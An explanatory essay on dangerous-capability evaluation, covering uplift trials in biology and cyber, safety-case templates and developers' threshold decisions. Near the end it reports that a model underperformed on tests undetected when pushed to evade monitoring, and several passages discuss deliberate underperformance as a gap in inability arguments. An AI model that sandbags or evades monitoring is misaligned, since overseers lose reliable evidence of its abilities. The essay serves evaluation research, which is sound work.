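Qwen3-8B solved every problem at least once when given the plan and finished parts, so there was no composition gap. Without help, it solved none of the four problems for which it could write every helper function. It solved only one problem alone, and it had failed in eight attempts to write a helper function for that problem. The study is too small to show how common either result is, and the researchers completed only 62 of the 80 planned unaided attempts.

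A plan helps more when it fits the task. On 38 problems from a school mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B solved two without help and 17 when given the right plan for each problem. It solved only five when given general advice to split the problem into steps, and five when given a plan for a different problem.

Planning can also help a model use information it already has. Meng and colleagues examined questions that a model had answered wrongly despite answering both sub-questions correctly. Giving the model those sub-questions in sequence raised its average score from about 7% to 40%. The score measured how closely the words of its answers matched the correct ones. Telling the model to think step by step helped less.

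These studies probably overstate what a planner could do on a new task. The teacher that wrote the competition roadmaps had seen the final answers, and Meng and colleagues' sub-questions came from a dataset that already divided each question correctly. A planner moving an unfamiliar website would have no finished solution to work from. However, it could revise its plan as it saw what happened, while the roadmaps were fixed.

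If a model passes every part but fails to combine them, an evaluator should therefore test it with the strongest planner and scaffold its users could obtain before concluding that it can't do the whole task. If it still fails, the evaluator should name the planner and scaffold when stating that conclusion.

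## What if a person supplies the skill that the model lacks?

A person can fill a gap in a model's skills, as a planner or an ordinary program can. Suppose the task is to move a company's website. The model can write scripts, configure servers and repair websites, but it fails every test of getting access to the machines. If every way of moving the site requires access, the evaluator can conclude that the model can't do it by itself. But the company's office manager, who couldn't move the site on her own either, has the password, so she can log in and let the model do the rest.

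### The skill missing from the pair

A claim that a model can't help anyone do harm has to treat the model and its user as one system. Let K stand for the model's skills, as before, and H for whatever the person can contribute, including passwords and equipment. The symbol ∪ means "together with". If the list of routes is complete, then:

T → (R₁ ⊆ K ∪ H) or (R₂ ⊆ K ∪ H) or … or (Rₘ ⊆ K ∪ H)

The evaluator can rule out the model and the person completing the task together only if every route requires something that both of them lack. The failed access test meets that condition only for users who also lack the skill it tested.

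| User | Can move the site without the model? | Can move it with the model? |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider with no password | No | No |
| The office manager | No | Yes |
| The company's engineer | Yes | Yes, perhaps faster |

The model helps the office manager most, because the manager has the one skill the model lacks and few of the others. An evaluator who tested the model only with outsiders would see no effect.

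Combining the two lists of skills gives only a rough idea of what the pair can do. The office manager may not notice when the model gives her a wrong command, so the pair may not benefit fully from its skill. She may also learn from the model as she works and gain skills that aren't on her list.

### What different users already have

In August 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published the article *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, which describes the same idea using ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. Its height represents how hard it is to reach, not how bad the outcome would be. The rungs of the ladder are the resources and expertise needed to get there. Each actor starts with some rungs, such as money, materials, staff or a laboratory.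 AI adds others, and the rest are still missing.

The article compares novices, trained experts, well-equipped organisations and states. A model that explains a process may bring a novice no closer to completing the task if the novice has no materials or equipment, but the same explanation could be the last thing needed by an organisation that has both. In one of the article's examples, expert researchers used specialised AI models to design viruses that infect bacteria. They produced and tested nearly 300 designs, of which 16 worked. They had to supply expertise, specially trained models and extensive laboratory testing, so the study shows little about what a novice could do.

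The ladder analogy has only one route, but real tasks may have several that require different subtasks. Still, the analogy shows that an evaluator can't judge how much a failed subtask matters without specifying who would be using the model.

An organised group can also share the work. Suppose a website move has three stages and a novice has an independent 20% chance of completing each. A novice working alone completes all three less than 1% of the time. If five novices each try every stage and the group uses whichever result works, the chance of completing a stage rises to 67% and the chance of completing all three to about 30%. A model that supplies the one skill the group still lacks could help the group a great deal, even if it made no visible difference to a novice working alone.

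### Uplift and its comparison group

*Uplift* is the improvement in what people can do with a model, compared with what they could do without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes measuring it as a ratio:

U = performance with the model ÷ performance without the model

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. The ratio depends heavily on what the comparison group can use. Suppose office managers succeed in moving a website 5% of the time with no outside help, 20% of the time with the internet, and 30% of the time with the internet and a model. The ratio is 6 if the comparison group has no help and 1.5 if it has the internet. The second ratio better measures what the model adds, because most people already have the internet.

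It is harder to decide whether the comparison group should be allowed to use older AI models. If it can use last year's model, the ratio measures only what the new model adds to it. If five new models in a row each had an uplift of 1.3 over the one before, no single comparison would look alarming, but together they would raise success almost fourfold (1.3⁵ ≈ 3.7).

When nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* treats this as a warning that the model has made a new group of people capable of the task. In a small study, however, an infinite ratio could easily occur by chance. If none of 20 people succeed without the model and one of 20 succeeds with it, the true success rate without the model could still be as high as 14%.

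A ratio also leaves out how many people are trying. Suppose 10,000 novices and 100 engineers each try to move a website. A model raises the novices' success rate from 0.01% to 0.05%, and the engineers' from 60% to 90%. The uplift ratio is 5 for novices and 1.5 for engineers, but the model adds about four successful moves among the novices and 30 among the engineers.

### Written knowledge

The largest gains in biology so far come from tests that people complete at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who could use several AI models with novices who had only the internet. The study had 57 participants and eight sets of problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval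 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of the two groups' odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself was about 3.4 times as high with the models.

Novices with models also scored higher than experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. The experts had no AI help and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the result doesn't show that the novices had become better biologists.

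On many of the tests, the models alone scored higher than novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 0.49 and novices with models scored 0.25. A novice can make a worse decision than the model would have, so testing the pair is not always the more cautious choice. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends testing people alone, the model alone and the two together. For an inability claim, the evaluator should use the highest of the three scores.

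In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study at Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) gave non-experts a longer written task: planning attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. Gupta and colleagues distinguished between help with writing a new plan and help with revising an existing one. By one measure, the models sometimes gave instructions of expert quality. But the study confirmed a material improvement in people's plans only for radiological weapons, so expert-quality instructions evidently don't always lead to much better plans.

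To measure how much a model helps people revise plans, the study compared plans that people wrote without a model on the first day with their revised plans from the second day, when they had a model. No group revised its plans without a model, so some of any improvement could come from having a second day to work on the plan.

A good plan doesn't show that someone can carry it out. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, and notes that this was evidence about writing protocols, not carrying them out. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a test that is closer to practical work. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes its 100 tasks, in which models interpret raw results from routine experiments, including failed ones. OpenAI thinks older tests may miss the ambiguity of such results because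 they use charts and images selected for scientific papers. But the models only interpret results that someone else has produced.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, models were outscoring virologists on written questions in the virologists' own specialities. METR (2026) explains that it was still unclear whether a novice could use a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, assigning 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

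The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which used safe materials and together modelled a procedure for producing a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, so they had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had their safety classifiers turned off, so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than how well the safeguards worked.

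The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have made completion anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than twice as likely.

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. The table compares the rates they assumed when planning the trial with the actual rates. The actual rates for the second and third tasks are calculated from the ratios and differences they published.

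| Core task | Expected, internet only | Expected, with models | Actual, internet only | Actual, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Second | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Third | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

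Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combined the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI models would make success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Under the statistical model's assumptions, there was about an 86% chance that AI helped at all. Combining tasks makes better use of limited data, but this analysis is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers chose it after seeing the trial's results. They tried three other versions of the statistical model and got similar combined estimates.

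The participants with models also got further through the tasks. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more participants with models than without reached the step. Active Site ran the trial, and its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, calls the overall pattern a positive trend. But these 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. As with other partial-credit scores, getting further didn't necessarily mean finishing the task.

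The trial doesn't show that the models had no effect. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that researchers decide in advance how large an uplift would matter, such as a fivefold increase, and then check whether the results rule it out. The upper limit of 2.62 rules out a fivefold increase for these participants and models, but not a doubling.

### From single tasks to the whole procedure

Helping people with one task may not help them complete the whole procedure. In the trial, 53 people with models completed the first core task, compared with 42 people without them. But only 12 people with models completed the second, so no more than 12 could complete all three, however much the models had helped with the first. Similarly, a model that helps office managers configure a server won't help them move a website if hardly any of them can copy the data.

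Completing the whole task also depends on the same people succeeding at every subtask. With models, 14 people completed the third core task, compared with nine without. But only four of those 14 completed all three tasks, compared with five of the nine. The numbers are small enough that the difference could be chance, but they show how a higher success rate on one task can accompany a lower rate across all three.

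Multiplying the separate rates for the three core tasks gives 1.2% for the internet-only group and 2.0% for the group with models, but the actual rates of completing all three were 6.6% and 5.2%. The estimates were too low partly because people who did well on one task tended to do well on others, and partly because nobody could attempt the third task before completing the first. The estimated rate for the group with models was also about 1.6 times the internet-only group's, when its actual rate was lower.

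The chain rule shows what would be needed to predict uplift for the whole procedure. If rᵢ is the uplift ratio at stage i among people who have already passed every earlier stage, then:

U = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

If that ratio were 1.42 at each of three stages, the uplift for the whole task would be about 2.9. But an evaluator can't use the trial's estimate of 1.42 in this formula, because it is for a typical task attempted by all participants, not for people who had passed the earlier stages. The researchers' statistical model estimated an uplift of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

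Even a participant who completed the core tasks would not have completed the procedure from start to finish. The organisers provided the laboratory and a stock of materials, and participants didn't have to use what they made in one task for the next. The trial therefore couldn't detect a composition gap, and Hong and colleagues say that the results don't show whether participants could set up a laboratory or carry out a complete project.

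### Practical skill or bad advice?

One main explanation for why strong test scores didn't produce a clear gain in the laboratory is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that people usually gain by watching and doing. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words. If this is the main obstacle, improving the written advice may not help much.

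The other explanation is that the advice was wrong. Hong and colleagues found that models often recommended incorrect materials for the second core task. People with models first requested materials sooner than people without them, but were no quicker to request the right ones. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues analysed the participants' conversations further in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). They found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Advice from 2026 models was more accurate.

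This makes the trial a poor guide to newer models. If wrong advice caused many of the failures, a more accurate model could help novices pass the same tasks even if their practical skill stayed the same. But novices might still fail to follow accurate advice correctly. As of October 2026, no published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with 2026 models.

Some participants may also have used the models badly. All of them had four hours of training, but 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for advice. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful on the first core task, the only one with enough successes to check. Someone with more experience with AI might have got better help from the same models.

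### Experts were not in the trial

The trial gives no direct evidence about experts. They might gain less than novices because they already know much of what they could learn from a model, or more because they can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that these abilities may explain why other studies have found AI useful to trained researchers. Prior biology experience made no clear difference to how much the models helped with the first core task, but everyone in the trial was a novice, so this result is weak evidence about people with years of training.

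Testing experts in the same way could be uninformative. If 90% of experts can already complete a task, the uplift ratio can't exceed 1.11, however useful the model is. Evaluators would need to use harder tasks or measure time, cost and the number of people required. An engineer who can already move one website a week might move five with a model, but a test of whether she can move one wouldn't measure the difference.

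Besides expertise, real attackers also differ from the trial's participants in time and resources. The participants could work only during the sessions, for at most 156 hours, whereas an attacker could continue for years. On the other hand, the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, so in CSIS's terms the participants had a novice's knowledge and some of an organisation's rungs.

Success in a laboratory also only partly determines the danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

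## What must a developer show before relying on failed subtasks in a safety decision?

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to weigh failed subtasks, uplift trials and expert opinion together. Companies in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and rail combine their evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the safety case relies on failed subtasks, the developer has to show why those failures rule out the harm and address the ways they could be misleading.

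### The cyber inability template

The template by Goemans and colleagues spells out an argument that developers had usually left implicit. It starts with the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then divides that claim into increasingly specific ones until each is narrow enough to check against evidence.

Two kinds of argument connect the levels. *Decomposition* splits a claim into smaller claims that together cover it. *Substitution* replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar that is easier to test. Both depend on assumptions, which appear next to the argument as *side-claims*. The template also lists *defeaters*, reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

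| Element | In the cyber template | In the website move |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model can't raise a non-expert to the level of a more skilled attacker | The model can't move a company's website |
| Decomposition | One claim for each way an attack could happen | One claim for each route |
| Substitution | Scores on hacking exercises replace skill against real systems | An invented shop replaces a real one |
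| Side-claim | The exercises represent real conditions | The invented shop is as hard to move as a real one |
| Evidence | Test results, expert opinion and people's scores on the same exercises | Failed attempts and their transcripts |
| Defeater | Evaluators may have chosen exercises that the model does badly on | A new migration tool may make the failed skill unnecessary |

Goemans and colleagues first divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, they describe *risk models*, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a technical person without security expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure.

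Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so the template relies on the developer to watch for them after release and withdraw the model if necessary. Goemans and colleagues note that this could fail because the harm could happen before the developer responds, and because developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Failed tests therefore support only the part of the argument about known kinds of attack.

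The developer next chooses proxy tasks, which in the main example are two sets of hacking exercises, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. The model may solve some exercises, as long as it doesn't help a non-expert perform as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level of attacker. To set that threshold, evaluators need to know how non-experts and apprentices score with only an internet search. The template includes a separate claim for each set of exercises, so the model has to stay below the threshold on both. This is sensible because a model that can't find new flaws may still be able to exploit published ones.

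Evaluators can then have people do the exercises using the model through a chat window, or let the model work as an agent. Goemans and colleagues consider agent tests important because a technically skilled attacker could build an agent that does better than the attacker would by chatting with the model.

The bottom level of the template contains the results, such as a score no higher than an apprentice's. The template also includes a side-claim that evaluators drew out the model's abilities, which could be false because of poor elicitation or because the model deliberately underperformed. Limited elicitation may be enough when the concern is novices, but states may have private training data that the evaluators lack. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting a cautious threshold to allow for this.

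The template leaves three side-claims without evidence. One, that every attack is either conventional or novel, is true by definition. The other two, which could be false, are that the choice of tasks and thresholds covers everything that matters about the proxies, and that poor elicitation and deliberate underperformance are the only important reasons evaluators might fail to draw out the model's abilities.

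The template also treats every claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that future versions could assign probabilities. For example, if a safety case depends on six claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is about 74% if they are independent, and between 70% and 95% if they aren't. One false claim would remove support for the conclusion that the model is safe, though it wouldn't prove the model dangerous.

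### Does failing the easiest scenarios rule out harder ones?

Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated abilities. They argue that if an AI model can't help with these, it is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This saves a lot of testing, but it assumes that any AI model capable of a harder scenario could also manage the easier ones.

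When a model fails an easier job, a developer can safely assume it will also fail a harder job that includes the easier one. For example, a model that can't move a single web page can't move a shop containing that page by the same method. But "easier" often means easier for people. An engineer might find a small blog easier to move than a large shop, while a model might move the shop but fail on the blog because the blog's old control panel works only with a mouse.

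Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* partly tests whether people can predict what models will find easy. Irregular gave two OpenAI models 226 challenges on real software and hardware, grouped by predicted difficulty.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than the medium ones. The difficulty predictions were still useful for the elite challenges, which neither model solved. The results show that a low score on tasks people consider easy can be a poor guide to a model's score on harder ones. They don't show that a model could fail every easy task and still do hard ones, because GPT-5.6 Sol solved some easy challenges.

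The ranking can also be wrong because it includes the attacker. A model that can't bring a non-expert up to apprentice level might still save a skilled team months of work. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that its members' safety policies generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded attackers, who may be able to do the most harm. A developer that tests only the easiest risk models therefore needs separate evidence about these attackers.

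### Declaring and justifying assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, identify three assumptions behind any claim that an existing model is safe because it failed its tests:

- The evaluators considered every relevant way of causing harm.
- A model that fails the proxy task can't do the dangerous one.
- The evaluators drew out the model's abilities.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions when the concern is misuse by people, but they see no clear way to do so for a model acting on its own. In the misuse case, the developer can give evaluators advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training.

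Predicting what future models can do requires further assumptions. Developers often look for simpler "precursor" abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. But Barnett and Thiergart point out in their companion paper that the two abilities could appear together if they have the same cause. For example, a company might treat scripting as a sign that models will soon be able to move websites. If both abilities depend on understanding technical manuals, one improvement in reading could produce both at once and leave the company no time to prepare.

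Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. If the justifications are inadequate, development should stop.

The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* answers part of this criticism. It argues that writing an argument down makes disagreements easier to find, and reports that feedback on the template had already revealed many. Both sides want developers to state their assumptions. They differ more over what to do when an assumption isn't well justified. The template records the problem, whereas Barnett and Thiergart would stop development.

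Publishing an argument makes it easier to find mistakes in what the developer wrote, but the fault-tree experiments suggest that it may not help reviewers notice what is missing. Reviewers could reduce this problem by listing routes themselves before they see the developer's list.

The AI Security Institute also says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the danger threshold. Suppose the threshold on a test is 60% and better prompts would add ten percentage points. A model that scored 10% would still be far below the threshold, but one that scored 55% would be above it.

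### Choosing which parts to test

Evaluators can't test every step of an attack equally well, so they have to decide which steps matter most. The Frontier Model Forum recommends describing the sequence of steps in an attack, known as a kill chain, and finding the bottlenecks that most often stop attackers.

Suppose an inexperienced engineer has a 90% chance of getting access to a website's server, an 80% chance of copying the data and a 5% chance of configuring a new server, each assuming the earlier steps succeed. The engineer's chance of completing all three is 3.6%. If a model raises the chance of getting access to 100%, the total rises only to 4%. If it instead raises the chance of configuring the new server to 50%, the total rises to 36%. A test of configuration therefore gives much more information about the model's effect than a test of access.

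The bottleneck differs between users and can change over time. Once a tool makes configuration easy, copying the data becomes the step most likely to fail, so developers may learn little about current risk from a bottleneck test run a year ago.

For cyberattacks, the Forum suggests testing whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at five things:

- planning an attack
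- finding and exploiting a flaw that nobody knew about
- writing complex malicious software
- gaining further access within a system
- attacking a well-protected target without human help

The last of these is close to an end-to-end task, while the others are parts of one. The Forum recommends considering them together, along with other evidence, because a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It acknowledges that the right combination is still unclear. This approach is more cautious than treating one failed bottleneck as proof of safety, but it gives developers a lot of discretion. Two developers with the same five scores could reach opposite conclusions, and outsiders would have no rule for deciding who was right.

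### Testing near the level of real concern

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) starts from the harmful outcome rather than the steps. A *tripwire capability* is an ability that would require a developer to introduce strong precautions. Karnofsky proposes pairing each one with a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant evaluation that people could in principle run and use within about a year. To test whether a model can help amateurs make weapons, evaluators might have it guide an amateur through an entire safe task of similar difficulty. To test whether it can help with cyberattacks, they could have staff typical of a mid-level state programme use it to attack organisations that had agreed to take part.

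The Nth Country Experiment is an early precedent. An American nuclear laboratory asked physicists with new PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. The laboratory tested most of the intellectual work together, rather than checking whether the physicists knew each fact it required.

Limit evals are expensive, so Karnofsky suggests using them to design cheaper tests. A team can use any test that it can argue is a prerequisite for passing the limit eval. The inference then has two steps:

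can do the dangerous task → can pass the limit eval → can pass the cheaper test

If a model fails the cheaper test, it can't do the dangerous task, provided that two assumptions are correct. The first is that any model that can do the dangerous task can pass the limit eval, and the second is that any model that can pass the limit eval can pass the cheaper test. The first assumption is easier to defend if the limit eval closely resembles the dangerous task. The second, like any claim that a skill is necessary, could be wrong because a model might pass the limit eval by another route. But evaluators can check it by running the limit eval occasionally. If a model that failed the cheaper test passes the limit eval, passing the cheaper test is not necessary and the second assumption is wrong.

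Limit evals also make it harder to dismiss a success. Karnofsky accepts that a model could pass one and still be unable to cause harm outside a controlled setting. But he argues that the developer should then act as if there is a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous ability, because no harder test would be practical.

### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic has separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and help with novel ones (CB-2). In July 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having reached CB-1 and released it with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse.

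A developer can treat a model as having reached CB-1, and add protections, when it is no longer confident that the model can't help someone make a weapon, even without proof that it can. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, says that model had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold because it could provide specific information useful even to experts. The summary also says that Anthropic had begun to give less weight to pass-or-fail thresholds and more to an overall assessment of risk, which involved judgement because the model had saturated many of the tests.

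The CB-2 decision is still an inability claim, and its meaning depends on how Anthropic defines the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes a change to the threshold's wording, recorded in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. The wording used to concern help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts, but it now requires that a model could in effect replace world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification rather than a substantive change.

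How much a failed subtask shows depends on how the threshold is worded. If the threshold requires the model to replace specialists throughout the work, failure at one essential stage is good evidence that the model is below it. But if the threshold is whether the model would help an expert team, the failure shows less, because the team may be able to do that stage itself.

A model can be below the threshold and still be dangerous when experts use it. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. A reader who saw only "CB-2 not reached" could easily miss both the risk and the uncertainty.

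Anthropic also compared Opus 5 with its earlier models. It reported that Opus 5 was about as good at AI research as Mythos 5, and was not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers. A comparison like this saves work, but if the developer underestimated the earlier model, it may repeat the mistake with the new one. Similar overall ability also doesn't guarantee similar ability at each subtask. A new model could be no better on average at running websites, but be the first to complete the one step that had stopped earlier models from moving a website.

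### Why OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical

OpenAI reached its decision about GPT-6 Astra mainly from what the model could do. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them.
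- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that Astra's preliminary results were strong enough that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. At that point OpenAI could no longer rely on the argument that the model was incapable, although it had not yet concluded that the model had reached that level.

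OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) concluded that the model had reached the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen related material in training, OpenAI built a new set of 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

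The ExploitBench score couldn't have settled the matter, because the first condition concerns unknown flaws and the benchmark uses known ones. The expert-led tests were much closer to the condition. They still required some judgement, since the condition refers to many systems and OpenAI's published examples from those tests involve one browser and one operating system. However, if OpenAI has overestimated the model, it will take unnecessary precautions rather than too few.

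An outsider who relied on the failures in Irregular's tests might have reached a different conclusion, because Irregular reported that the abilities it observed were not enough for successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular may have defined "hardened" differently, and they tested different systems. But the failures in Irregular's tests don't outweigh the successes in OpenAI's, since a model needs only one working method for each target.

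In Irregular's results, too, a single component test could have been misleading. Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51% on tests of evasion, or avoiding detection, yet the average success rate on a separate set of multi-stage attacks rose from 27% to 59%. An evaluator who had chosen evasion as the bottleneck would have seen almost no difference between the models and missed the large improvement in carrying out whole attacks. The attacks may not have required much evasion, in which case evasion could still be a bottleneck against defenders who are looking for intruders.

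Anyone arguing that a similar model is unable to do a task will also have trouble ruling out deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on tests without detection in experiments that pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI cautions that its evidence comes largely from such experiments. Even so, finding nothing suspicious in the model's reasoning would not be enough to show that it failed a subtask because it was unable to do it.

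Developers may also need this evidence long before release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's framework required safeguards even for use inside the company because of Astra's abilities. An inability argument made just before release would come too late to justify omitting such safeguards during development.

### A worked argument for the website move

Suppose a company wants to let a model maintain its websites without a person approving each action. It will do this only if the model is very unlikely to be able to move a site to another hosting company by itself. The company's safety case might look like this:

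| Part of the argument | What the company states |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 4 of the model, working alone with a command line, internet access and 10 million tokens, would complete a move in fewer than 2% of attempts |
| Completion | Visitors can use the site at its usual address after the old server is switched off |
| Routes | A copying script, a migration tool, the new hosting company's automatic transfer, or any other way of copying the site |
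| Failed skill | Directing visitors to the new server by getting the site's address record changed |
| Test result | No successes in 300 attempts, one on each of 300 practice sites |
| Test's error rate | Engineers and a more capable model failed 2 of 40 attempts with the same instructions and tools |
| Expiry | 31 December 2026, or earlier if the model, its tools or its token budget changes |
| Overturned by | One verified move by the model alone, or a route that doesn't require the model to get the record changed |

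The address record tells visitors' browsers which server to contact. The company chose this step because it comes after the data has been copied, whatever method the model uses. The argument can therefore cover copying methods that nobody has listed.

To check whether the step is necessary, the company asked engineers to move a site without changing the record. They found two ways. The old server could forward visitors to the new one, but only until the old server was switched off. A hosting provider could also give the old server's address to a new machine, so the company limited its claim to moves between providers that don't share addresses.

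In the test, the site has already been copied, and the model can use any method to get the record changed, including asking a practice support desk. After the 300 failures, the 95% upper bound on the model's success rate in the test is:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

But the test may sometimes fail a model that would have succeeded in the real job. The engineers and the more capable model failed 5% of their attempts, and with only 40 attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 15%. If the test wrongly fails the tested model equally often, the upper bound on its real success rate is:

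1.0% ÷ (1 − 0.15) ≈ 1.2%

This combines two limits, each at 95% confidence, so the company can be at least 90% confident in the result. The result also assumes that the model wouldn't do better at this step during a whole move than in the test. The company looked for faults that affect only the tested model by reading the transcripts, doubling the token budget and training a copy of the model on a correct demonstration, but the model still never succeeded.

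The 1.2% is below the company's limit of 2%, so the evidence supports the claim, but only for a single attempt. If the model tried to move a site four times, the chance of at least one success could be almost 5%, and over 100 attempts it could be as high as 70%. The company could use this argument to justify a short trial in which it stops the model after a few attempts, but not to leave the model unsupervised indefinitely.

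The argument also doesn't cover cases where a person or a second model changes the record for the tested model. If the new hosting company started changing the record as part of its automatic transfer, the 300 failures would still be accurate but would no longer support the claim.
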